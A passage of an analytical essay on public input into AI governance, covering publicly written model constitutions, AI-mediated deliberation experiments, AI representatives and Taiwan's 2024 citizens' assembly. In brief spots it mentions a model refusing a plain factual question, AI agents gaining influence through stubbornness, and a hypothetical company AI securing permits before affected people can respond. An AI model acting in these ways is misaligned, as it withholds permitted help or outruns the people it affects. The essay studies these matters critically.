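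It is hard to say which version is closer to what the public wanted. Fewer than a third of forum participants wanted to use stages of life often, so participants might have welcomed the removal of age. But most wanted long-term survival to count, and the revision largely removed it. The advocates had good reason to worry about discrimination, but the forum participants had no say in the change.

Revising principles before a crisis would at least expose such conflicts while people have time to discuss them. Alabama waited too long to revise its 2010 plan, which denied ventilators to some patients with severe intellectual disabilities or dementia. The state withdrew those rules only after a complaint to federal officials, who announced a settlement in April 2020. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health was more active, publishing its *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for COVID-19*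 (2020) on 7 April and revising it 13 days later and again in October. Maryland's plan had no official owner who could collect comments and issue a new version.

### Publicly written rules for AI models

AI companies have also asked the public for a different kind of principle, the kind that guides how a model behaves. Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles known as a constitution. A model compares pairs of possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developers use those choices to train it.

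In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write the list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. Its 1,002 participants were American adults who had at least heard of generative AI and who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. On Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They didn't discuss the statements with one another, so this was closer to a consultation than to an assembly.

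The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they thought training couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements. Software then split the participants into two groups based on how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the proportion of one group that agreed by the proportion of the other. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. They chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

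They then reworded the successful statements as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this amounts to majority rule. The scoring gives some protection, because a statement that one group dislikes will score badly, but it protects only groups the software detects. Suppose 5% of the people in each of two groups have a disability, and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement still scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily.

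About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer when the evidence was clear. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why it wasn't, while the other model refused to answer.

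So principles written by the public can change what an AI system does without obviously reducing its abilities. No governor has to activate them, because a trained model applies its training in every conversation. However, the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed any particular principle. Conflicts between principles are usually the hard part in a crisis, but the researchers didn't ask participants how the model should resolve them and left that to the model.

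The exercise also shows that a list of principles can become outdated. The researchers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot in 2023 had no means of reporting anything. AI agents that can send emails do have the means, so the question of whether they should report illegal activity now needs an answer.

OpenAI tried a different method in *Collective alignment* (2025). It showed about 1,000 people in 19 countries sets of four possible answers to the same request and asked them to rank the answers and explain why. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

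OpenAI kept the final decision partly because someone judging a single answer may not consider what would happen if millions of people received similar ones, for instance in a campaign of political persuasion. But participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether OpenAI had understood their views. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules, so the public has the least influence over the rules that matter most when something goes badly wrong.

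Anthropic's current constitution is mostly the work of insiders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and credits Anthropic colleagues and several Claude models among its other contributors. The acknowledgements also list outside reviewers. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, counts fifteen, including two Catholic clergy. Anthropic consulted more widely than a company needs to, but nobody chose the reviewers to be representative of the public.

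*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, objects that Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts the company above everyone else and is so thorough that it makes open questions look settled. The worry seems reasonable, though a vague constitution would leave even more to the company. The document's purpose is also narrower than its name suggests, since it describes how Claude should behave, not when Anthropic's managers should release a model or restart training. Citizens who want to influence those decisions need principles addressed to the managers.

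Askell and colleagues offer useful advice for anyone writing principles in advance. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations their authors didn't expect. They make an exception where mistakes would do serious harm, where individual judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. An emergency in which a company stands to lose a lot of money could meet all three conditions.

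### A two-week decision

To see how much a principle can settle, suppose a citizens' panel met last year and agreed on this one:

"When a dangerous AI model can also protect people, offer it first to those who keep essential services running, whether or not they can pay. Don't release it to everyone until independent experts find that this would do more good than harm."

Suppose a company has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. On 1 March the company learns that a competitor will publish a similar model on 15 March for anyone to download. Attackers will then be able to find whatever flaws are left. The company has two weeks to help organisations repair their systems, but it can safely supervise only 40 organisations. Two hundred apply: 90 hospitals, 30 water and power companies, 20 banks, 55 retailers and advertising firms, and 5 software makers whose products run in most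 of the hospitals.

| Question | Settled by the principle? | What is left to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company sell places to the highest bidders? | Yes: no | Nothing |
| Can a retailer go before a hospital? | Yes: no | Nothing |
| Can the company release the model to everyone on 1 March? | Partly: only if independent experts agree | Who counts as independent, and how sure they must be |
| Which hospitals and utilities get the 40 places? | No | Whether to favour the largest or the most vulnerable, or draw lots |
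| Do banks and software makers count? | No | What "keep essential services running" means |
| Do foreign hospitals count equally? | No | Whether the duty stops at the border |

The principle immediately excludes the 55 retailers and advertising firms. It also rules out the options that would tempt the company most, such as auctioning places. If the company takes two days to choose among the rest, the successful applicants have 12 days for repairs. A panel that started deliberating on 1 March would probably use up all 12.

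But the 120 hospitals and utilities alone would fill the places three times over. The software makers are a worse problem, because repairing one of their products could protect hundreds of hospitals, yet a strict reader might exclude them for not running a hospital. The panel could have noticed this by trying its wording on a few invented cases, as was done for the Maryland framework. Adding "among these, choose whoever can protect the most people" would probably put all five software makers near the top and leave 35 places.

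Some of the remaining decisions belong with specialists, who can find out which hospitals have the weakest systems. But whether foreign hospitals count equally is a question of values. If the panel still existed, its members might be able to answer it in a day. Otherwise, the company would have to guess what they wanted, and its guess would probably suit its own interests.

The competitor's announcement also affects how the second half of the principle applies. The panel presumably assumed that holding a model back would keep its abilities away from attackers. After 15 March, attackers will have something similar anyway, so a general release might mostly help defenders. The principle can account for this fairly well because it requires experts to compare good with harm, which a flat ban on releasing dangerous models would not have allowed.

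None of this binds the company by itself, but a government could write the principle into law or into its contracts with AI companies, and require a company that departs from it to publish its reasons within a few days. Maryland's framework had no force until the governor acted, which suggests paying particular attention to what happens if officials do nothing. A government could instead put the citizens' principle in force from the first day of an emergency, and let a named official suspend it only by giving reasons in public.

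## Experiments with AI that mediates or replaces discussion

Citizens who agree on a principle in advance can't foresee every question it will raise, such as whether foreign hospitals count equally. When such a question comes up in a crisis, AI might help a panel answer it sooner, or estimate what the members would say without calling them together. Some systems draft common statements for people considering a question. Others predict whether people would agree with a statement they have never seen. AI representatives discuss the question with each other on people's behalf, without those people taking part. As AI takes over more of the discussion, people spend less time on it but have fewer chances to hear something that changes their minds.

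Most of the evidence here comes from experiments whose results nobody had to act on, unlike the consultations governments and companies have run with AI.

### AI that drafts common statements

The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants worked in groups of about five and never talked to each other directly. A typical round went like this:

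1. Each person spent five minutes writing down what they thought and why.
2. A language model drafted many candidate statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person had written.
4. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the leading candidates.
5. People ranked those candidates themselves and wrote critiques of the winner.
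6. The system used the critiques to draft revised statements, and people voted again.

A round took about 15 minutes.

According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the part of the system most responsible for producing statements that groups endorsed was the simulated election, which uses predicted rankings to choose among drafts. Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the model has drafted three statements: lower it now, leave it alone, and try it in local elections first. It predicts that two people would rank them "lower, try, leave", two would rank them "leave, try, lower", and the fifth would put the trial first and lowering the age second. Although only one person ranks the trial first, it wins because it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two.

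To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead. The AI's statements were about 20% longer, and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

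The critiques also helped. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revisions didn't use the critiques. People ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

Groups also ended up less divided. The researchers measured the gap between the shares of a group that agreed and disagreed with a position, so a group split four to one would score 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average, but it didn't change in an experiment in which 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions. Human mediators seem to have had a similar effect in the rounds they won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

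The experiment most like a citizens' assembly was an online trial in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for assemblies, chose 200 people to reflect the UK population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and covered nine questions, including climate change and the minimum wage. Opinion moved noticeably on some questions. For instance, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%.

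But the trial saved most of its time by having no expert witnesses or fact-finding. Goodin and Niemeyer's jurors changed their minds more while learning about the rainforest road than while discussing it, so the organisers may have left out the more important stage. The Habermas Machine can't check facts either. If everyone in a group starts with the same mistaken belief, the group's statement will probably repeat it.

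Faster drafting saves much less time. The AI wrote its statements within seconds, whereas human mediators needed several minutes. If "several" means five, a panel that needed two drafts on each of 20 points would save a little over three hours. That would help in a four-day meeting, but recruitment and the official response take months. Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention a revision of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys that took 20 years and numerous rounds of feedback. Better drafting might have shortened each round, but drafting is unlikely to have taken up most of the 20 years.

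An assembly of 200 split into groups of five would also produce about 40 separate statements on each question, which somebody would have to combine. Tessler and colleagues expect that newer models could take in the opinions of hundreds of people at once, but they didn't test groups larger than five.

### AI that predicts agreement with new statements

The Habermas Machine predicts what people will think of a statement and then asks them. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, rely more heavily on the predictions. Social choice theory is the mathematics of voting, and it usually deals with a short list of fixed options, whereas a policy statement could say almost anything. Their method uses a language model to answer two types of query:

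- A discriminative query asks how strongly a particular person would agree with a particular statement.
- A generative query asks for a new statement that suits a particular group. It specifies a number, r, and the model looks for the statement that makes the r-th highest level of agreement in the group as high as possible.

In a group of 20, setting r to 20 produces a statement that even the least satisfied member can accept, while setting it to 1 produces one that a single member loves and the other 19 may hate.

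The goal is a short set of statements that represents everybody in proportion. With 100 people and five statements, each statement must represent 20 people. The procedure looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, matches it to that group, and repeats this with the remaining 80 until everyone is matched to a statement.

Fish and colleagues proved that if the model answers every query perfectly, the result has a property they call balanced justified representation. In this example, it means that no 20 people would all rate some statement at least 6 out of 7 while each rates their assigned statement below 6. This protects minorities better than the scoring rule in the Collective Constitutional AI project did, but only minorities large enough to be entitled to a statement. A group of 5% has no guarantee unless the set grows to 20 statements.

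Language models don't answer perfectly, so a sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the guarantees to models whose answers are only approximately right. It also adds a limit on the total length of the statements.

In a pilot, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion policy and condensed the answers into five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements, and 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive on such a divisive subject, but the pilot involved no discussion, so the result concerns opinions people already had.

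Most of the time saving would come after people have explained their views, when officials could test a new proposal against the predictions within minutes, without contacting anybody. The software company in the earlier example could ask how the panel would feel about treating foreign hospitals equally. How much it should trust the answer depends on how relevant the members' earlier comments are to foreign hospitals.

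Collecting views can also be quick. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used an AI interviewer that talked with each participant for 45 minutes about their life and their views on wages and hiring. It completed more than 90 interviews, at least 67 hours of conversation, in two days. Another model then estimated each person's support for specific proposals, and participants could object if they thought their estimate was wrong.

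Fulay and colleagues also tested with 181 people whether those on the losing side would accept a decision more readily if they could explore other participants' predicted views and listen to recordings of their experiences. People who did this rated the decisions as more legitimate and trusted them more, even though everyone saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. They weren't consistently more willing to engage with others, however. The decisions also had no real consequences for participants, because no employer would change anyone's pay as a result of the study.

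### AI representatives that deliberate for people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI representatives with 746 people recruited to resemble the US population in age, gender, race and politics. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities. On cybersecurity, for example, the priorities were securing phones and computers, making companies pay when attackers use their AI, certifying products, and giving people better tools to protect themselves.

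Everyone went through three processes in random order:

- **Direct discussion.** The participant debated the budget with four AI agents playing other people, while another AI system drafted the policy.
- **AI representative.** An agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- **Single AI.** One model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone, using that interview and four invented ones.

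At the end, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10 on average, the AI representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Most preferred taking part themselves. The researchers also measured how much of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion a representative could close. The gains below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's ratings vary.

| What participants rated | Gain from taking part directly | Gain from a representative | Share of the gap recovered |
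|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, in a questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |

Anthis and colleagues emphasise the 68% and the 82%. The other two percentages, which come from dividing the gains in their results, make the representatives look less satisfying. The fairness result is stronger because the remaining difference between a representative and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

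A bigger difficulty is that "direct discussion" involved only one human. The 82% figure compares the representatives with a debate against four bots, which may be very different from a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer a representative or a discussion with other people, but they hadn't tried discussing with other people in the study. Some had trouble even with the bots. One said it was difficult to keep up with them, while another, who had been represented, said "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

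People who already used AI or felt positively about it tended to be more satisfied with all three processes. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a German study of 1,850 people, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. AI sceptics were especially reluctant. If sceptics stay away from a panel on AI policy because it uses AI, the panel's conclusions will be too favourable to AI, and recruiting the right mix of ages and incomes won't correct that.

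### Who wins when agents negotiate

Before involving real participants, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated deliberations in which agents represented invented people. They varied the instructions that each invented person gave their agent, then measured the agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to what that person wanted. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their person's preferences in numbers or spoke later in each round. Agents that used Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those that used Mistral Large had the least. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference.

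In a second set of 6,000 deliberations, which used only Google's Gemini models, a group's budget was on average 6.2 percentage points closer to a person's wishes if that person had an agent in the group than if they didn't. Each extra ten words per message from the agent brought the budget another 0.36 points closer, and each step down a ten-point scale of cooperation brought it 0.34 points closer. If these effects add up, changing an agent from 5-word to 100-word messages and from the most cooperative setting to the least would gain the person about 6.5 points, roughly as much as having an agent at all.

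A word limit and a random speaking order would remove some of these advantages. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, and users may want it. In the human experiment, people whose agents were less cooperative more strongly preferred the AI representative to direct discussion. If everyone asks for a stubborn agent, nobody gains an advantage, and agreement may become harder to reach.

The agents had agreed too easily in 1,000 earlier simulations, where they wrote rules for groups of AI agents that work together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had no disagreements left, and 916 of the 1,000 sets of rules required human approval for some kinds of action. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed total forces agents to give something up. Real citizens would probably have disagreed more about the rules, and agents could reach a quick consensus just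 because the underlying models produce similar opinions.

### Habermolt

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found further signs of this on a public website where AI agents representing users deliberate continuously. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It regularly checks for open deliberations and joins those where it judges its notes good enough. In each one, it writes an opinion for its user, may propose a common statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The website counts the rankings with the same voting rule as the Habermas Machine. Users don't have to be present or even know that a deliberation is happening.

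By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues used software to score how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. The average similarity score was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. The comparison isn't an experiment, because users chose when to give an interview, and only 33 opinions came from interviews. But it suggests that an agent without a fresh interview tends to write what its model would say anyway.

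Users were supposed to catch such mistakes. They could edit anything their agent had written, and the site emailed them each week about an action that seemed likely to misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site, only 8 revised an opinion. Most of the others probably never looked, though they may have been satisfied. In a crisis lasting a few days, even a conscientious user might not open the weekly email until after the decision.

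The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges rated them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them, where 2 means the statement gives a direction but no specifics. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed sharply about whether these still represented the users. An official with two days to decide would get little help from a statement that everybody accepts because it is too vague to commit them to anything.

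### Would the person have reached the same view?

These experiments measured whether people were satisfied, thought the process was fair, endorsed the statements or felt represented. They mostly didn't measure whether an AI representative reaches the view that the person it represents would hold after a real deliberation. The case for using AI representatives in an emergency depends on their doing this.

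Suppose a woman would give 20% of a budget to safety testing before a deliberation and 50% after it. An AI representative that finishes at 20% matches her original opinion but doesn't reflect what she would have learned. She might still be satisfied with it, because she hasn't learned those things either.

Anthis and colleagues found that participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after a representative had taken their place. A representative that stuck to its person's original budget would therefore have missed a fair amount of change. Some of that change may be noise, though, since people often answer differently when asked twice, and the experiment had no group that simply answered again after a break.

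A proper test would start by interviewing a few hundred people. Their representatives would deliberate, and the researchers would record each one's final position. The same people would then deliberate together for several days on the same evidence, without knowing their representatives' conclusions. A representative would pass if its final position was closer to its person's later view than that person's original view was. Some participants should answer twice without deliberating, to show how much opinions drift by themselves.

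Low and colleagues credit Jarrett and colleagues (2025) with formalizing the target, which is that a representative should lead the group to the same outcome that its person would have. Jarrett and colleagues showed that trained models can come close when a group is looking for consensus. But a group can reach the right outcome even if individual representatives are wrong, provided their errors cancel out. The people represented might reasonably care about both the group's outcome and whether their own representative is accurate.

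### Extending old deliberations to new questions

Some researchers would go further and simulate the deliberation itself. *사회적가치도입을위한제안* (Leike, 2023), a Korean translation of the post *A proposal for importing society's values*, describes one way to do this. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, expected AI systems to become involved in hard decisions, such as which research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve. He proposed training language models on records of real people deliberating about values, then using the models to simulate deliberations on questions that no group had discussed. He offered the idea for discussion and said it wasn't necessarily OpenAI's plan.

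If this worked, it would almost eliminate the delay. Citizens would deliberate at their own pace for years, and officials could get a simulated answer to a new question within minutes.

Researchers could test simulated deliberation by training a model on most of a collection of deliberations and having it predict what the remaining groups recommended. They would need to know how often two human panels agree on the same question. If two panels agree on 80% of recommendations, a model that matches 78% is nearly as good as a second panel. The model should also predict recommendations better than a simple poll taken before the deliberation, since otherwise the simulation adds nothing.

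The test questions would have to be as new to the model as the questions a crisis would raise. A model trained on panels about bus lanes and hospital budgets might do well on another panel about bus lanes but fail on a question about disloyal AI systems. Training material would also be scarce, since even the OECD's collection has only a few hundred processes, and few if any dealt with an ongoing emergency.

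*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues more ambitiously that AI could allow "democratic regulation at AI speed". In its hypothetical example, a powerful company plans a project that will displace many people, and its AI system obtains the permits before those people can respond. AI representatives of the public might then negotiate limits on the project in real time.

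They don't think generative social choice is enough for this, because a model that extrapolates from people's past preferences isn't accountable to them and assumes their preferences stay the same. They would rather give representatives a structured account of people's values. In one method they describe, an AI interviewer asks people what they pay attention to when making a hard choice. Participants then judge whether somebody who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and their answers form a map of which values should apply in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair.

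A map of values with reasons attached might well extend to new situations better than a list of preferences. But the 89% is another measure of fairness, and it came from people who had time to answer questions. How such representatives could stay legitimate while working too fast for people to oversee them is an open problem, according to Edelman and colleagues.

To test their claim, researchers could stage a dispute over a fictional project and give the AI representatives an hour to negotiate with an AI system working for the company behind it. A panel of affected people would then spend two weeks on the same evidence and decide whether to accept the deal. The company's side should be free to try to manipulate the representatives, because a real company might. The panel should be able to overturn the deal, because otherwise the exercise would test the representatives' predictions but not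 their accountability.

### How much faster could a decision be?

With a standing panel already in place, AI interviewers could probably talk to 90 members in two days, and their representatives could finish a discussion that evening. Officials would have a result on the third day, which is well within a two-week decision window but would have been too slow for the order that withdrew Fable 5, which took about a day. Agents working from old notes, as they do on Habermolt, could have answered within hours. But their opinions sounded the most alike, so this method has the weakest evidence that it represents anybody.

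Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, think this trade-off is unavoidable. They call deliberation "inherently slow" because people need time to understand other views and reconsider their own, and they want AI to make information easier to get without reducing the time people spend thinking. The Habermas Machine experiments are some evidence against this view, since opinions converged within about an hour. But the participants hadn't heard any experts, and nobody checked whether they would still hold their new opinions after a week of reading.

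AI representatives may have one advantage over people in an AI crisis. Anthis and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that these agents could consider confidential information that a company or government can't share with the public. Confidentiality was an obstacle for the Lockdown Debate and would have been one in June 2026. But using confidential information would make mistakes harder to catch, because users who can't see the evidence can't easily tell whether their agent changed position for a good reason.

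AI representatives are therefore safest to use for decisions that people can reverse. If a government wanted to halt the training of a model, the representatives could advise on the first day, and the human members could meet within two weeks to confirm or end the halt. Each time, officials could publish how far the representatives' advice differed from the members' decision. A few years of these records would show whether the representatives should have a bigger role.

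## AI-assisted consultations already carried out

Several governments and companies have now used AI to consult the public on a large scale, mostly about AI itself. An experiment can end once participants have rated the deliberation, but these organisations still have to decide what to do with the answers, which can take longer than collecting them. The objection from speed therefore depends on both how long organisers take to get from a question to findings and how long officials then take to act.

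### Taiwan's assembly of March 2024

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, has described the best-documented case in several talks. Fraudsters were using AI to fake people's likenesses in online advertisements, and the government didn't want to respond with top-down censorship. According to Tang, the ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what people should do together. It then chose 447 people to represent the population, and they met online at tables of ten. AI only facilitated the discussions, and anyone with an idea had to convince the other nine people at the table before the idea could advance.

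Tang says, "We translated those ideas into law." A digital signature act passed in May 2024 and a fraud act in July. Impersonation scam advertisements fell by more than 94% within 12 months after the fraud act took effect.

If this account is right, citizens deliberated in March and had a law by July, which is very fast. Official records support most of Tang's numbers but only part of the account of the law.

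The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports 1,760 valid replies to the 200,000 messages, a response rate of just under 1%, though Tang remembers "thousands". From these replies, the organisers selected people to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. They also recruited digital industry workers, who filled 12 of the 44 groups. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* confirms that the assembly took place on 23 March with 447 participants, who used the lab's online platform.

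Tang also says the participants mirrored the population in education and occupation, which is doubtful. About 88% had at least a college degree. The organisers wanted roughly 54% of participants to be people who need a computer or the internet for work, but 93% were. Few people who struggle with computers took part, and they might have had different views on how much users should do to spot a fake.

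The assembly took one afternoon. Each group watched two videos of about four and a half minutes, discussed a set of policy options, and sent two questions to a panel of experts. The platform timed the speakers, set their order, encouraged quiet participants to speak, and transcribed what everyone said. Tang adds that small language models combined the groups' ideas, a job that usually takes human facilitators a week.

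In this deliberative poll, 436 people completed both questionnaires, according to Liu (2024) in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. The "before" figures here are the "after" figures minus the changes the ministry reports.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |
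| Government should suspend AI systems that break information standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Government should impose large fines on platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Platforms must make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |

An ordinary poll would have given officials much the same answer on three of these proposals, and sooner. It would have misled them badly on the algorithms proposal, where support fell by 27.5 points during the afternoon. There was no comparison group, so some of that drop could have come from answering twice, but it was far larger than the changes on the other proposals. Officials couldn't have known beforehand which proposal would lose its support, which is a fairly good argument for holding even a short discussion.

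### From the assembly to the fraud act

| Date in 2024 | Step | Days from the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Seven scholars advise on reading materials and speakers | 46 before |
| 29 February | Ministry holds a press conference on amending the signature act | 23 before |
| 23 March | Assembly meets | 0 |
| 17 April | Ministry meets Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | 25 after |
| 9 May | Cabinet approves the fraud bill | 47 after |
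| 12 July | Legislature passes the fraud act | 111 after |
| 31 July | Government promulgates it | 130 after |

The amendments to the signature act predate the assembly. The ministry's list of press transcripts dates the press conference on them to more than three weeks before the assembly, and the Taipei Times (2024) quoted Tang in early March hoping that the legislature would pass them quickly.

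The fraud act is harder to judge. The assembly's subject was "information integrity", and none of its four questions mentioned fraud or advertising. The questions were whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats, help users and raise standards. Fraud did come up, since one conclusion in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* is that platforms should prevent the spread of "false and fraudulent information". But in its fuller account, the ministry claims only that the event "will also correspond to" the Cabinet's bill.

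Other parts of the government trace the law to a different source. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice (2024) presents the anti-fraud laws it drafted as a way to carry out the government's existing anti-fraud guidelines. A report by the Control Yuan, the state's watchdog, describes two earlier versions of those guidelines and amendments to five laws. The Cabinet's package also went well beyond anything the assembly discussed. The Taipei Times reported that, besides making platforms remove scam advertisements, the package raised penalties for fraudsters and gave the police more surveillance powers. Euroview's *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024) reports that platforms would also have to verify who was paying for an advertisement.

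Most likely, the government was already working on fraud, and the assembly gave it evidence that the public would support tough rules for platforms. The assembly may also have influenced details of the bill, which required a disclosure in any advertisement that used a deepfake of a person. This is similar to the labelling that 90% of participants supported.

The clearest response to the assembly was a smaller, quicker step on model testing. About 88% of participants wanted the government's new AI evaluation centre to test whether language models meet standards for information integrity. Twenty-five days after the assembly, the Ministry of Digital Affairs asked the four companies to submit their models to the centre, and Meta and OpenAI preliminarily agreed, according to the ministry. The centre had opened in December 2023, so the testing wasn't wholly the citizens' idea either, but officials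 met the companies specifically to follow up the assembly.

The 94% fall in scam advertisements is Tang's own figure. Even if correct, it is evidence that the law worked, not that citizens wrote it. The law was strict. *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules* (Shan, 2024) reports that platforms had 24 hours to remove a fraudulent advertisement after the government notified them, or face a fine of up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000). Enforcement was still difficult, and Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* describes a later plan to punish Meta for failing to verify the names of Facebook advertisers.

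Taiwan took 157 days to get from the scholars' meeting to the legislature's vote, which is quick for legislation but much too slow for a two-week decision window. If AI did save a week of facilitators' work, it shortened the whole process by about 4%, which fits the earlier finding that stages other than the meetings take most of the time. A ministry that already had a panel and briefing materials could probably repeat the afternoon session within days.

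### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

AI has done much more to speed up the collection of opinions. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. A human interviewer doing eight interviews a day would need about 40 years to do as many.

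The AI interviewer asked everyone the same questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Other software based on Claude then sorted the interviews by what people hoped for and feared, and a small research team removed identifying details before analysing the results. Anthropic published the findings on 18 March 2026, at least 11 weeks after the interviews ended.

The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that this probably made them more positive about AI than other people. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears. About 23,000 participants lived in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

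At about the same time, Anthropic (2026) ran a more representative survey of 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov, which set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each state. Job losses worried 70% of people who didn't use AI, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. A consultation that reaches only users would therefore understate the worry, no matter how many of them replied. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

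| Consultation | How organisers found people | Discussion between participants | From question to findings | From findings to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, March 2024 | Random texts, then matching by age, gender and region, plus digital workers | One afternoon | 46 days from the scholars' meeting to the assembly | 25 days to the meeting with companies |
| Anthropic's interviews, December 2025 | Open invitation to Claude users | None | At least 11 weeks after the interviews | No specific decision announced |
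| Anthropic's survey, November to December 2025 | Quotas from an online panel | None | Over seven months from the first answers | No specific decision announced |

Anthropic wasn't trying to settle an urgent question in either project and could presumably have published a rough summary much sooner. But it also hadn't asked people to help make a particular decision. It says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and it planned a further study of how Claude affects people's wellbeing. These are reasonable uses of research, but they don't oblige the company to change its plans.

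The interviews prompted some reflection. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, then explained, when the interviewer asked why, that they wanted more time with their families. But nobody had to answer someone who disagreed with them. In Taiwan, an interviewer who spoke to each person separately might have recorded overwhelming support for disclosing algorithms without learning how weak that support was.

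### Meta's forums and California's fires

Meta has organized discussions among larger numbers of people. In 2022 it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, in small online groups, to discuss bullying and harassment in its virtual reality platform. It worked with the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. Two forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants from several countries. They discussed topics such as how open chatbots should be with their users and how long companies should keep data.

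These figures come from a Noema essay by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford. She thinks the forums proved that deliberation can work on a large scale. But she doesn't identify anything Meta changed because of them or say when it received and acted on the results, so her account supports a claim about size but not about speed.

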